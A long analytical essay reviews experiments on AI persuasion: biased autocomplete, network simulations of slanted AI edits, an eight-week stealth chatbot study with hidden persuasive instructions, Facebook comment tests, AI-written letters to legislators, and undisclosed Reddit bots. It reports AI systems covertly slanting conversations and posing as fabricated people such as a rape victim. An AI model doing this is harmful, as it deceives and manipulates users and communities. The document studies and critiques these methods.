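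This conformity is unusual because the game paid people to match, and there was no right answer to learn and nobody to disapprove. The penalty for seeming to be an AI is also uncertain, because students may have guessed "AI" whenever they found a description awkward.

The statistics also make the pattern look firmer than it is, because each row of the table is a single group. The experiment had 127 students in total, including some in further conditions, but members of a group influence one another, so a group of 24 is closer to one observation than to 24. The drop with eight agents may be a real pattern or may be peculiar to that group. In another group, eight agents running on a weaker model were less consistent from round to round, and the similarity of the final descriptions was 0.73 instead of 0.53. Chen, Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that the agents' consistency matters, but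 this comparison also has only one group in each condition.

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) also hid which voices were AI. Their participants passed on opinions instead of describing a shape, which makes the experiment closer to a synthetic consensus. The researchers placed 25 statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease on a grid, with 14 on one side of the question and 11 on the other. At each position on the grid, a new participant saw the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. After eight rounds, the researchers scored each opinion as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation as the variance of the scores.

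Polarisation started at nearly 1 and fell to 0.45 in a network of people only, to an average of 0.36 in networks of only xAI's Grok, and to 0.20 in a network that was half people and half Grok. In the mixed network, the statements denying the link with disease disappeared entirely, so low polarisation doesn't mean that the two sides met in the middle.

Gaubert and colleagues call these results preliminary. They ran the human and mixed networks only once each. Judging by the reported interval, the 21 runs with Grok alone had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 difference between the human and mixed networks. Another run could easily reverse their order. The experiment also can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the researchers asked each person what the group would accept and then dismissed them.

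Only the two experiments with mixed groups hid which voices were AI, and in one of them the students knew that any partner might be an AI. Neither measured whether people changed their opinions, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when people mistake AI voices for real residents. If the dislike that Chen, Liu and colleagues found is real, AI voices should have more influence when they are hidden than when they are disclosed. The chats in Song and colleagues' experiment were also short, about 24 minutes in total, and nobody expected to meet the agents again. Normative pressure may be much stronger in a neighbourhood group where members have known one another for years and a newcomer, human or AI, has had time to make friends.

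### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI can also influence people without joining the discussion, by suggesting what to write. Suppose the retired nurse is writing to the local paper about the sales tax. She types "The new tax would", and her writing assistant suggests "shorten the wait at the clinic". She may accept the suggestion because it is true and saves her typing.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to argue that it is, and others had one set up to argue the opposite. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those writing without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely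 to report the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

The first result might just show that people accept convenient text. The survey is better evidence of influence, because the assistant made no suggestions while people answered it. But someone who has just written a post in favour of social media may want their answers to match the post.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) covers issues on which people may have firmer views. These included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The two experiments had 2,582 participants, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. *Science Advances*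 published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*.

Both the participants' texts and their attitudes in the later survey moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift in attitudes at about 0.5 points on a 1–5 scale, or about 12.5 points on a 0–100 scale. A good chatbot achieves as much in several minutes of open argument. The comparison is rough because the issues and questions differed, but it suggests that a few half-sentences can have a surprisingly large effect.

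Attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text, so the effect can't depend entirely on people coming to believe the text they accepted. Seeing the suggestions must also influence attitudes, perhaps by bringing one side's arguments to mind while a writer is looking for something to say.

The assistant gave people arguments for the same side whatever their politics, so personalisation played little part. Its opportunity to influence them came from the timing of those arguments.

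The researchers had introduced the bias deliberately, so these results show what a slanted assistant could do but don't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are. The results also come from single sessions. Someone who uses an assistant every day might absorb its slant more fully, or might learn to ignore the suggestions. The closest evidence on repeated use comes from other tasks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves.

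### Writing tools in a group discussion

When several people in a discussion use such tools, the tools can also change what the others see. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, built a simulated social network and put 680 people from the United States into groups of five. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four GPT-4o tools: one chatted with the user, one suggested a way to start, one commented on drafts and one wrote replies.

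The reply tool always offered three versions: one agreeing with the comment, one neutral and one disagreeing. Users chose the agreeing version 49 per cent of the time and the disagreeing one 21 per cent. They chose the agreeing version 51 per cent of the time on basic income and 43 per cent on cats and dogs. Such a tool might make a thread look more united than its members are, by making agreement the easiest thing to post. But people avoid arguments with strangers anyway, and the experiment did not show how often the same users would have agreed without the tool.

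There is one hint that AI help affects how united a group seems to its members. People in groups without AI judged that 34 per cent of the other members shared their values, compared with 43 per cent in groups whose tool commented on drafts. Møller and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinion of basic income changed, so it is unknown whether this feeling of agreement has any further effect.

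The chat tool increased the average comment from 19 words to 29, but participants rated these comments as less informative and lower in quality than comments in groups without AI. They also suspected about 40 per cent of the other members of using AI, compared with 14 per cent in groups without it. If readers learn to skim text that seems generic, a campaign that relies on such tools may produce more comments but receive less attention.

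### Slightly biased edits across a whole network

A writing tool might influence a large population even if its effect on each reader is too small to notice. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility by measuring the bias of real models and then simulating its effects. Neither step involved human participants.

The researchers gave nine language models posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn the arguments into posts, or improve the posts, while keeping the original meaning. LinkedIn offered its users a similar feature for more than two years. The researchers then used classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples, to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

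All the models shifted the opinions in the texts, mostly in similar directions. They made posts more favourable to gun control and feminism, for example, and less favourable to atheism. A model's own stated opinion on a topic predicted the direction only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41. The models expressed a positive view of atheism when asked directly, even though their edits shifted posts against it. Asking a chatbot for its political opinions could therefore miss the bias in its editing.

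The companies that run these tools can also change the bias, perhaps without meaning to. Tsirtsis and colleagues separately tested the feature on X that uses Grok to explain a post, using 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's explanations supported the anti-abortion posts more often than the posts for abortion rights. Most of the difference came from one of X's published instructions to the model, which was to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

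The simulation uses a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly averages their own starting opinion with the opinions they see around them:

New opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen in others' posts

Here λ (lambda) is stubbornness, the weight people give to their own starting view. The AI changes only the last term, because people see one another's posts after the AI has edited them.

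Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.5, λ is 0.3, and the tool moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. The average post then reads as 0.53, a bias of 0.03. After one round, the average opinion is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53, or 0.521. People now write posts from this higher position, the tool moves those posts up again, and the next average is about 0.534. The average opinion settles at about 0.557, so the total shift is nearly twice the original bias.

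If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the general result is:

Long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In this formula, *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives an edit, which is 0.9 in the example. The multiplier is 1.9 when λ is 0.3 and 4.7 when λ is 0.1. More stubborn people keep pulling the average back towards where it started. If λ is above 0.5, the long-run shift is always smaller than the one-off bias.

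Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts, with made-up starting opinions and edits based on those of Google's Gemma 3. When 60 per cent of users had all their posts edited, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This is the most extreme case they report, and it probably requires people who are very easily influenced, because the simple formula allows a multiplier of 8.9 only if λ is about 0.1 or less. That limit is only a guide, since the Gemma-based edits were less regular than the formula assumes.

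The simulation's credibility depends on how people behave, and experiments with people give mixed evidence. The simulation assumes that users of the tool publish every edit. People in Møller and colleagues' experiment were more selective. In the groups with the chat and conversation-starter tools, fewer than one comment in five clearly overlapped with the AI's text. The simulation also assumes that readers give a post the same weight whether or not it sounds machine-written, but people in that experiment rated many AI-assisted discussions as worse.

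On the other hand, the model leaves out the effect that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found. In the simulation, a biased edit changes what other people read but not the writer's own opinion. If writers' opinions also shift towards the suggested text, the average opinion could move further than the model predicts. A test would have to randomly assign the tools within a real community, follow it for months, and measure the opinions of both people who write with the tools and people who only read.

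## Field experiments in ordinary chatbot use

People mostly use chatbots for tasks such as planning a trip, fixing a spreadsheet or understanding a letter from the tax office, and hardly ever to have their politics challenged. An operator who wants to persuade them therefore has to do it during those conversations. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A more careful operator could be less blatant by adding a few lines to the chatbot's hidden instructions that tell it to bring up a policy only when it fits the subject.

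*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this quieter approach on 3,160 American voters. It also measured how often a persuasive conversation would take place, whereas paid survey experiments guarantee one.

### Three months with a new assistant

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, to stand in for products like ChatGPT. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences, so the new assistant would have some information about them from the start. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks with it, such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42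 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly assigned the 3,160 active users to three groups. For 1,422 users, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. The 1,106 people in the control group kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey at the end of the eight weeks.

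Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people, since few Americans have firm views on it and it can come up naturally when someone asks about jobs, money or automation. The instruction allowed the chatbot to mention it briefly once per conversation, with a sentence or two of argument, and only if an opening arose. If a user asked how to budget after losing a job, the chatbot might say that some people propose a basic income for people who lose work, and give a reason to like or dislike the idea. From 5 August to 28 September 2026, every participant earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

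### How often the message arrived

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see the message at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics story in the assistant's daily news digest and suggested conversation starters on economic topics. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

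The assistant did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned basic income. When it was supposed to oppose the policy, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. According to an automatic classifier, it argued its assigned side in only 1.2 conversations per person on average. In the stealth conversations that named basic income, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The average member of the stealth group therefore read roughly 120 such words over two months, a little more than half of what the overt group read in one sitting.

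### A tenfold difference

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, which the researchers combined into one scale. The table shows how far each treatment moved people towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question scale, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
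| Same scale, in points from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is borderline. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which tests for movement only in the intended direction, but the ordinary confidence interval starts at zero. The 1-point change in support for a monthly payment is not distinguishable from zero. An earlier calculation used that 1-point change to estimate that a quiet chatbot might change 10 positions per 1,000 users, but the interval runs from no gain to 37.

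The timing also favours the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, when some of the stealth mentions were weeks old. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted. If the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is still four times the stealth effect.

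### Why the mentions did so little

The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never encountered the argument. Assignment to the group raised the chance of encountering it at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that increase gives an estimate of 0.068 standard deviations for the people the argument reached, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

The tenfold gap arose partly because the mentions were rare and partly because they were weak, and their weakness mattered more. Reaching everybody would have roughly doubled the stealth effect, but the overt conversation would still have been about five times as persuasive. In the terms of Zaller's theory, which Velez and colleagues use, most people rarely or never received the message, and those who received it mostly did not accept it. A passing remark in a conversation about something else lacks the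 sustained, fact-heavy argument that makes chatbots persuasive in survey experiments.

To test whether more mentions would have persuaded people more, the researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction and predicted how many openings that person would give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that more mentions would not help, because the experiment could not reliably detect a small difference. If persuasion grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have moved by only about 0.05 and 0.02 standard deviations.

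The seven weekly surveys taken during the experiment have the same problem. They showed no detectable effect and no sign of growth, but they could not have distinguished a slow rise to 0.034 from noise.

The mentions may have worked briefly and then worn off. The stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who gave the assistant an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who gave it one within seven days. The researchers ran this comparison after seeing the main result, and they caution that people who talked about money the day before a survey may differ from others, so the comparison can't establish a cause.

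The assistant was able to persuade. In a separate test with 1,000 people on Prolific, the two models behind it, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted views of basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation. A hidden instruction also shifted opinions in a trial where the subject was certain to come up. During the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

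Repeated questioning may explain the gap between the Prolific results and the 0.36 for the overt conversation. The voters had answered a question about basic income nearly every week for three months, and stating an opinion repeatedly may have made it harder to change, much as writing down an answer made Deutsch and Gerard's students less likely to conform. If so, the field experiment's estimates of both effects are somewhat too low. But the two samples also differed in other ways that could explain the gap.

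### What users noticed

Even with so few mentions, people in the stealth group were more inclined than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (by 0.11 each). The researchers added these questions to their plan partway through and treat the answers as exploratory.

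The instruction is a poor trade for an operator, because it reduced goodwill about three times as much, in standard deviations, as it increased persuasion. However, the stealth group did not trust the assistant any less and sent about as many messages as the others. Participants were paid to use the assistant, which would have kept some of them there, so the experiment can't show how many paying customers would have left.

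More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice. People who had the overt conversation were 1.55 standard deviations more inclined to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues also took 437 real messages that the stealth assistant had answered with a mention of basic income, and generated a new reply to each under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which answers users like scored the stealth replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. These scores are only predictions of people's preferences, but they agree with what the participants reported.

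### How often politics comes up

An operator who doesn't want to force a subject has to wait for users to raise it. On the researchers' platform, economic problems appeared in 1.8 per cent of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 per cent. Abortion appeared in 0.04 per cent and immigration in 0.3 per cent, so a campaign on either issue would have had far fewer openings than the one on basic income did.

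Records from commercial chatbots also show few conversations about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude. The conversations took place from 21 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, made up 5.75 per cent of conversations, and elections or voting made up 0.51 per cent. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent, or 25 conversations in the sample, which is the upper end of the estimate according to EconoTimes.

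*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data Anthropic released for April and May 2026, uses a narrower definition and finds a similar pattern. Politics was the main subject of about half a per cent of American conversations, roughly as many as home furnishing, and only 3 per cent of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about a fifth in eight states with primary elections in May, compared with 22 states that voted later.

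*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that only 4.8 per cent of the political ones concerned elections and voting. Policy and legislation accounted for about 18.7 per cent, and government services for about the same share. People asked what a rule meant or how to word a letter to an agency. These conversations still give a politically slanted assistant some opportunities to influence users, since someone who asks how to claim a benefit may be receptive to a remark about who is to blame for the paperwork.

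Election-related use rises sharply close to a vote, which these averages don't show. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 per cent of American Claude conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the September share, and about 10 per cent touched on politics. In 2024, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity across Anthropic's products reached just over 1 per cent in the weeks before the US vote. The two figures cover different periods and products, so they can't give a growth rate, but the share probably did rise between the two elections.

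Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want Claude's help weighing the options or deciding.

The stealth experiment is least informative about these conversations. It ended five weeks before Election Day, and its assistant brought up a subject that the user usually hadn't asked about. If the retired nurse asks her assistant, the evening before the vote, what the county sales tax would pay for, she has chosen the subject, is reading closely, and has probably heard little about it from anyone else. A slanted answer would work more like the overt conversation than like a passing mention, and its effect would have no time to fade before the vote. Velez and colleagues expect political questions to come mainly from users who follow politics closely and are therefore hard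 to sway. That should hold for a presidential race, but even these users may know nothing about a county judge.

All the Claude figures come from one company's product, which people use heavily for business and schoolwork. Users of other chatbots may talk about politics more or less often.

### Assistants that remember their users

Velez and colleagues gave participants four weeks to get used to the assistant because familiarity might make it more persuasive. Users of commercial assistants have had much longer, and many of these assistants now remember earlier conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied how a few days of such use affect people. Their experiment measured several things that may affect persuasion, including closeness, willingness to take advice and how much people reveal about themselves, though it did not involve political persuasion.

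The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships with other people for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot used summaries of the previous days' conversations. For a second, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and habits. For a third, it had no memory.

Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful, but these ratings rose just as fast without personalisation. Closeness averaged between 4.16 and 4.22 in all three groups and rose by 0.15 points per session. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but every group used a chatbot, the topics changed from day to day, and the analysis left out people who dropped out before the fifth session.

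Personalisation initially made people less willing to follow the chatbot's advice. After the first session, both personalised groups were about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations below the third group. The gap narrowed over the week, especially for the group with questionnaire profiles. The researchers suggest that people find a chatbot presumptuous when it seems to know them too soon. But on the first day the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember, only instructions on how to personalise its replies, so those instructions must explain its poor start.

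Memory seemed to affect how much people revealed. In the conversation logs, personal disclosures increased in every group and increased fastest with the chatbot that remembered, though participants did not describe those conversations as more intimate. Averaged over the week, the difference was small, at 3.3 disclosures per session against 3.0, and could be due to chance. If the difference is real, an assistant with a memory would gradually collect the kind of information used to tailor messages, without its users noticing that they were telling it more.

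After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the groups, comfort with human advisers had fallen since the start. The group with questionnaire profiles showed no such fall for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues think that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so replaces people less easily. The experiment can't show that the conversations caused the fall, because every group used a chatbot. A person who stops asking friends about politics would hear fewer objections to whatever the chatbot says, but nobody in this study discussed politics.

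The stealth experiment provides little evidence on whether trust makes the mentions more effective. Participants who trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Easier and harder than real life

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well outside studies as inside them, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already have achieved visible results with it. The stealth experiment suggests a reason they might not have, at least for persuasion through everyday assistants. How strongly it supports that explanation depends on how its conditions differ from those a real operator would face.

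The experiment favoured the persuader in several ways. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported basic income or ideas close to it, and opinions on a more divisive issue would probably move less. Payment kept people talking, and the digest story and conversation starters steered some of them towards economics. An operator who wanted to sway an election about abortion or immigration would find fewer openings and meet more resistance.

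The experiment limited the assistant's persuasiveness in other ways. The instruction was deliberately mild, and the consent form warned people that they might see persuasive material. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train it further, although training with a reward model made open chatbots clearly more persuasive in the British experiments. They also did not slant the sources that the assistant found when it searched the web. Slanted sources could matter a good deal, because a user who asks for facts and gets a one-sided selection of true ones sees no stray remark about basic income that might raise suspicion. Political campaigns are already trying to influence what chatbots find and repeat about them.

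The experiment also does not show what happens over years. A chatbot that people consult every day could keep renewing a small effect that would otherwise fade within days. Most participants saw the argument no more than a few times, so it is unclear whether repeated mentions would add up or only keep a small shift in place. A shift of 1 percentage point, if it is real, could decide a close election when chatbots follow the same instruction with millions of people.

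Velez and colleagues expect outsiders to catch an operator who tries this, since the persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers and auditors can ask the same questions month after month. This should work for a chatbot that pushes everyone in the same direction, but less well for one that, like their own assistant, tailors its argument to what each user already believes. An auditor using a new account with no stated opinions might see nothing unusual.

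## Field experiments with comments and letters

Unlike participants in the stealth experiment, the people in some field experiments had not agreed to take part in a study and did not know they were being studied. Researchers showed Facebook users comments written by real people, and sent text written by language models to American state legislators and to members of a debating forum on Reddit.

### Two comments under a Facebook post

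For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. They first collected comments by advertising posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users. Only about 1 per cent of viewers commented, and most of the comments were hostile. Even in areas where Republicans had won less than 30 per cent of the vote, 9.5 per cent of viewers clicked a supportive reaction such as a "like", but about 55 per cent of comments took a conservative position. Fewer than one comment in five gave a reason. Real comment sections can therefore misrepresent their audience even without AI.

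In March and April 2025, Donati and Song showed a post about environmental justice to 1,054,015 other users. Within each area, Facebook's testing tool randomly assigned people to see the post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Software hid any new comment as soon as somebody wrote it, so users could not influence one another.

Users could see how many comments a post had, but they had to click to read them. The table shows roughly how many users per 100,000 took each action:

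| Action | No comments | Supportive | Mixed | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any engagement | 485 | 532 | 547 | 572 |
| Opening the post | 254 | 303 | 303 | 302 |
| Reacting, commenting or sharing | 20 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| Clicking the link | 228 | 231 | 240 | 262 |

Both supportive and opposing comments made people more likely to open the post, which makes sense because users could see only the number of comments before opening it. Opposing comments also raised link clicks by 15 per cent and interactions (reactions, comments and shares) by 43 per cent, while supportive comments had no clear effect on either. The 43 per cent increase amounts to only about 9 more people per 100,000, because hardly anyone interacts with an advertisement. Most of the additional interactions supported the organisation, so the opposing comments may have provoked its sympathisers into defending it.

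These results come from very few comments, with three posts in each condition and only six comments in the opposing condition. Leaving out any one post changed the results little, but other comments might have different effects. The difference was also smaller in visits to the organisation's website than in link clicks. Visits rose by about 19 per 100,000 users with opposing comments and 11 with supportive ones, though Donati and Song consider this count less reliable.

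### Effects on attitudes and donations

Donati and Song could not tell from Facebook's data whether the comments changed anyone's opinion, so they ran a survey experiment with 3,868 people on Prolific. Each participant saw three posts, which had either no comments, two supportive comments each, or two opposing comments each. Participants also entered a $100 lottery and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to Color of Change if they won.

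Without comments, 73 per cent of participants promised to donate something. Opposing comments lowered this by 5.3 percentage points, or 7.2 per cent in relative terms, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 9 points estimated from the group sizes. The average amount promised fell by $2.60, or about 10 per cent. Opposing comments also moved attitudes 0.12 standard deviations away from the organisation's position, about a third of the effect of the overt conversation about basic income. The two studies covered different issues and both measured attitudes almost immediately, but 0.12 is still a lot for six short comments that mostly gave no reasons. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or donations.

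Opposing comments may have reduced donations because people took them as evidence of what others think. Participants could earn money by correctly guessing how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement about racial inequality. Democrats who had seen opposing comments guessed that progressive views were less common. Republicans' guesses changed less, and the change could be due to chance, while independents' guesses did not change. But opposing comments reduced donations among Republicans as well as Democrats, so changed beliefs about what others think can't be the whole explanation. The comments may also have persuaded people or made the organisation seem less legitimate.

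An appeal with 15 per cent more clicks and 7.2 per cent fewer donors among those who click would end up with about 7 per cent more donors, so the Facebook figures alone might suggest that hostile comments help a campaign. This calculation assumes that the additional visitors are as willing to give as the others. Donati and Song doubt that, because relatively more of the additional visitors came from conservative areas.

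Neither experiment tested AI-written text. Donati and Song deliberately used comments by real people, so the results show what AI comments could do if readers believed that people had written them. Readers who suspected AI might give the comments less weight, as students in the laboratory did with descriptions they thought were AI-written. The results also come from one organisation and one divisive issue. If they hold more widely, someone who posts fake comments will gain more by attacking an opponent's message than by praising their own.

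### AI-written emails to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators' offices would answer AI-written emails as if constituents had sent them. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on 12 of these letters. According to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), they then generated 1,200 letters, 100 for each position on each issue.

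In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, researchers report that they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, or four to five each. The legislators' offices replied to 17.3 per cent of the human-written emails and 15.4 per cent of the AI-written ones. The gap is 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 3 points if half the emails were of each kind.

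Reply rates were almost the same for both kinds of email on gun control and health policy. On education, the AI-written emails received slightly more replies, but the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about 4 percentage points lower.

Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign of credibility, because a busy legislator would probably not answer a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical. Earlier researchers used reply rates to test whether legislators discriminate against constituents with Hispanic, Black or Muslim names. But a reply doesn't show that the legislator read the email, let alone changed their mind, since an assistant may have sent a polite standard answer. An office may also leave an email unanswered but still count it as opposition to a bill, so reply rates could understate influence as well as overstate it.

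The human-written emails were not genuine constituent mail either, because students wrote them to legislators all over the country. The experiment therefore compared two sets of emails written without local knowledge. A resident who mentions a particular clinic might get more replies than either. Legislators later told Kreps and Kriner that missing local details helped them spot fakes, and some represented districts so small that they could recognise a false name.

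GPT-3 also made mistakes that current models would rarely make. One email described its author, Rebecca Johnson, as a single father. A newer model could also add a local bus route or the name of a school, so AI-written emails would probably look more convincing today. But legislators' offices now know that such emails exist and may be more suspicious of all their mail.

The experiment also did not test a synthetic consensus, because each legislator received only a few emails rather than forty on one side of one question. The varied wording would matter more in a large campaign. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on internet rules in 2017, only 6 per cent of the 21.7 million comments were unique, which made the manipulation easy to detect.

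Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and public meetings, and less on how much mail they get. This would protect the councillor from the property company, but it would also reduce the influence of the residents who spent an evening writing to her. A councillor in a small town may also be unable to afford a poll.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view at least partly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to take part in these discussions.

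The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers randomly assigned to posts. Generic replies were based only on the post. For personalised replies, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the text for harm before an account posted it.

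| Kind of reply | Share awarded a delta | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

Personalisation made little difference here too. The unrounded gap between personalised and generic replies is 1.2 percentage points, but the intervals imply that the true gap could be from about 7 points in favour of generic replies to 10 points in favour of personalised ones. The experiment was far too small to confirm or contradict the slight benefit of personalisation found in the British experiments.

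The AI's lead over humans is much larger, but that comparison wasn't randomised, because the human figure comes from comments that forum members chose to write. Those comments include careless remarks, whereas each AI reply was selected over 15 others. The AI accounts also answered only posts that did not require knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If people who stayed unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates would be too high.

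The replies also contained false testimony from accounts posing as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, examines such claims as one of the ways the accounts gave themselves authority. Some of the deltas may have been awarded for the invented experience rather than the argument. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to present the same argument with and without the claimed identity.

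A delta is also a public acknowledgement, and the researchers did not measure whether the new opinion lasted. The experiment avoided the artificial setting of a paid survey, but it took place in an unusually receptive community. People on this forum had asked for counterarguments and were ready to read them, unlike voters who delete campaign texts.

The draft states that no user ever raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, and suggests that AI botnets could therefore blend into online communities. However, Reddit itself hid the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts within two weeks, as reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

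### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject's importance made the study necessary "even if it meant disobeying the rules". In a later statement quoted by Ho, they argued that experiments with consent "lack ecological validity", because people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them.

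The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. In CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), they wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected to the invented identities and to the profiling of people who had not agreed to it, and said that community-level experiments affect communities as well as individuals. The ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", and the moderators accused the researchers of switching to personalised ones without consulting it again. They also argued that the research showed nothing new and that publishing it would encourage others to run similar experiments.

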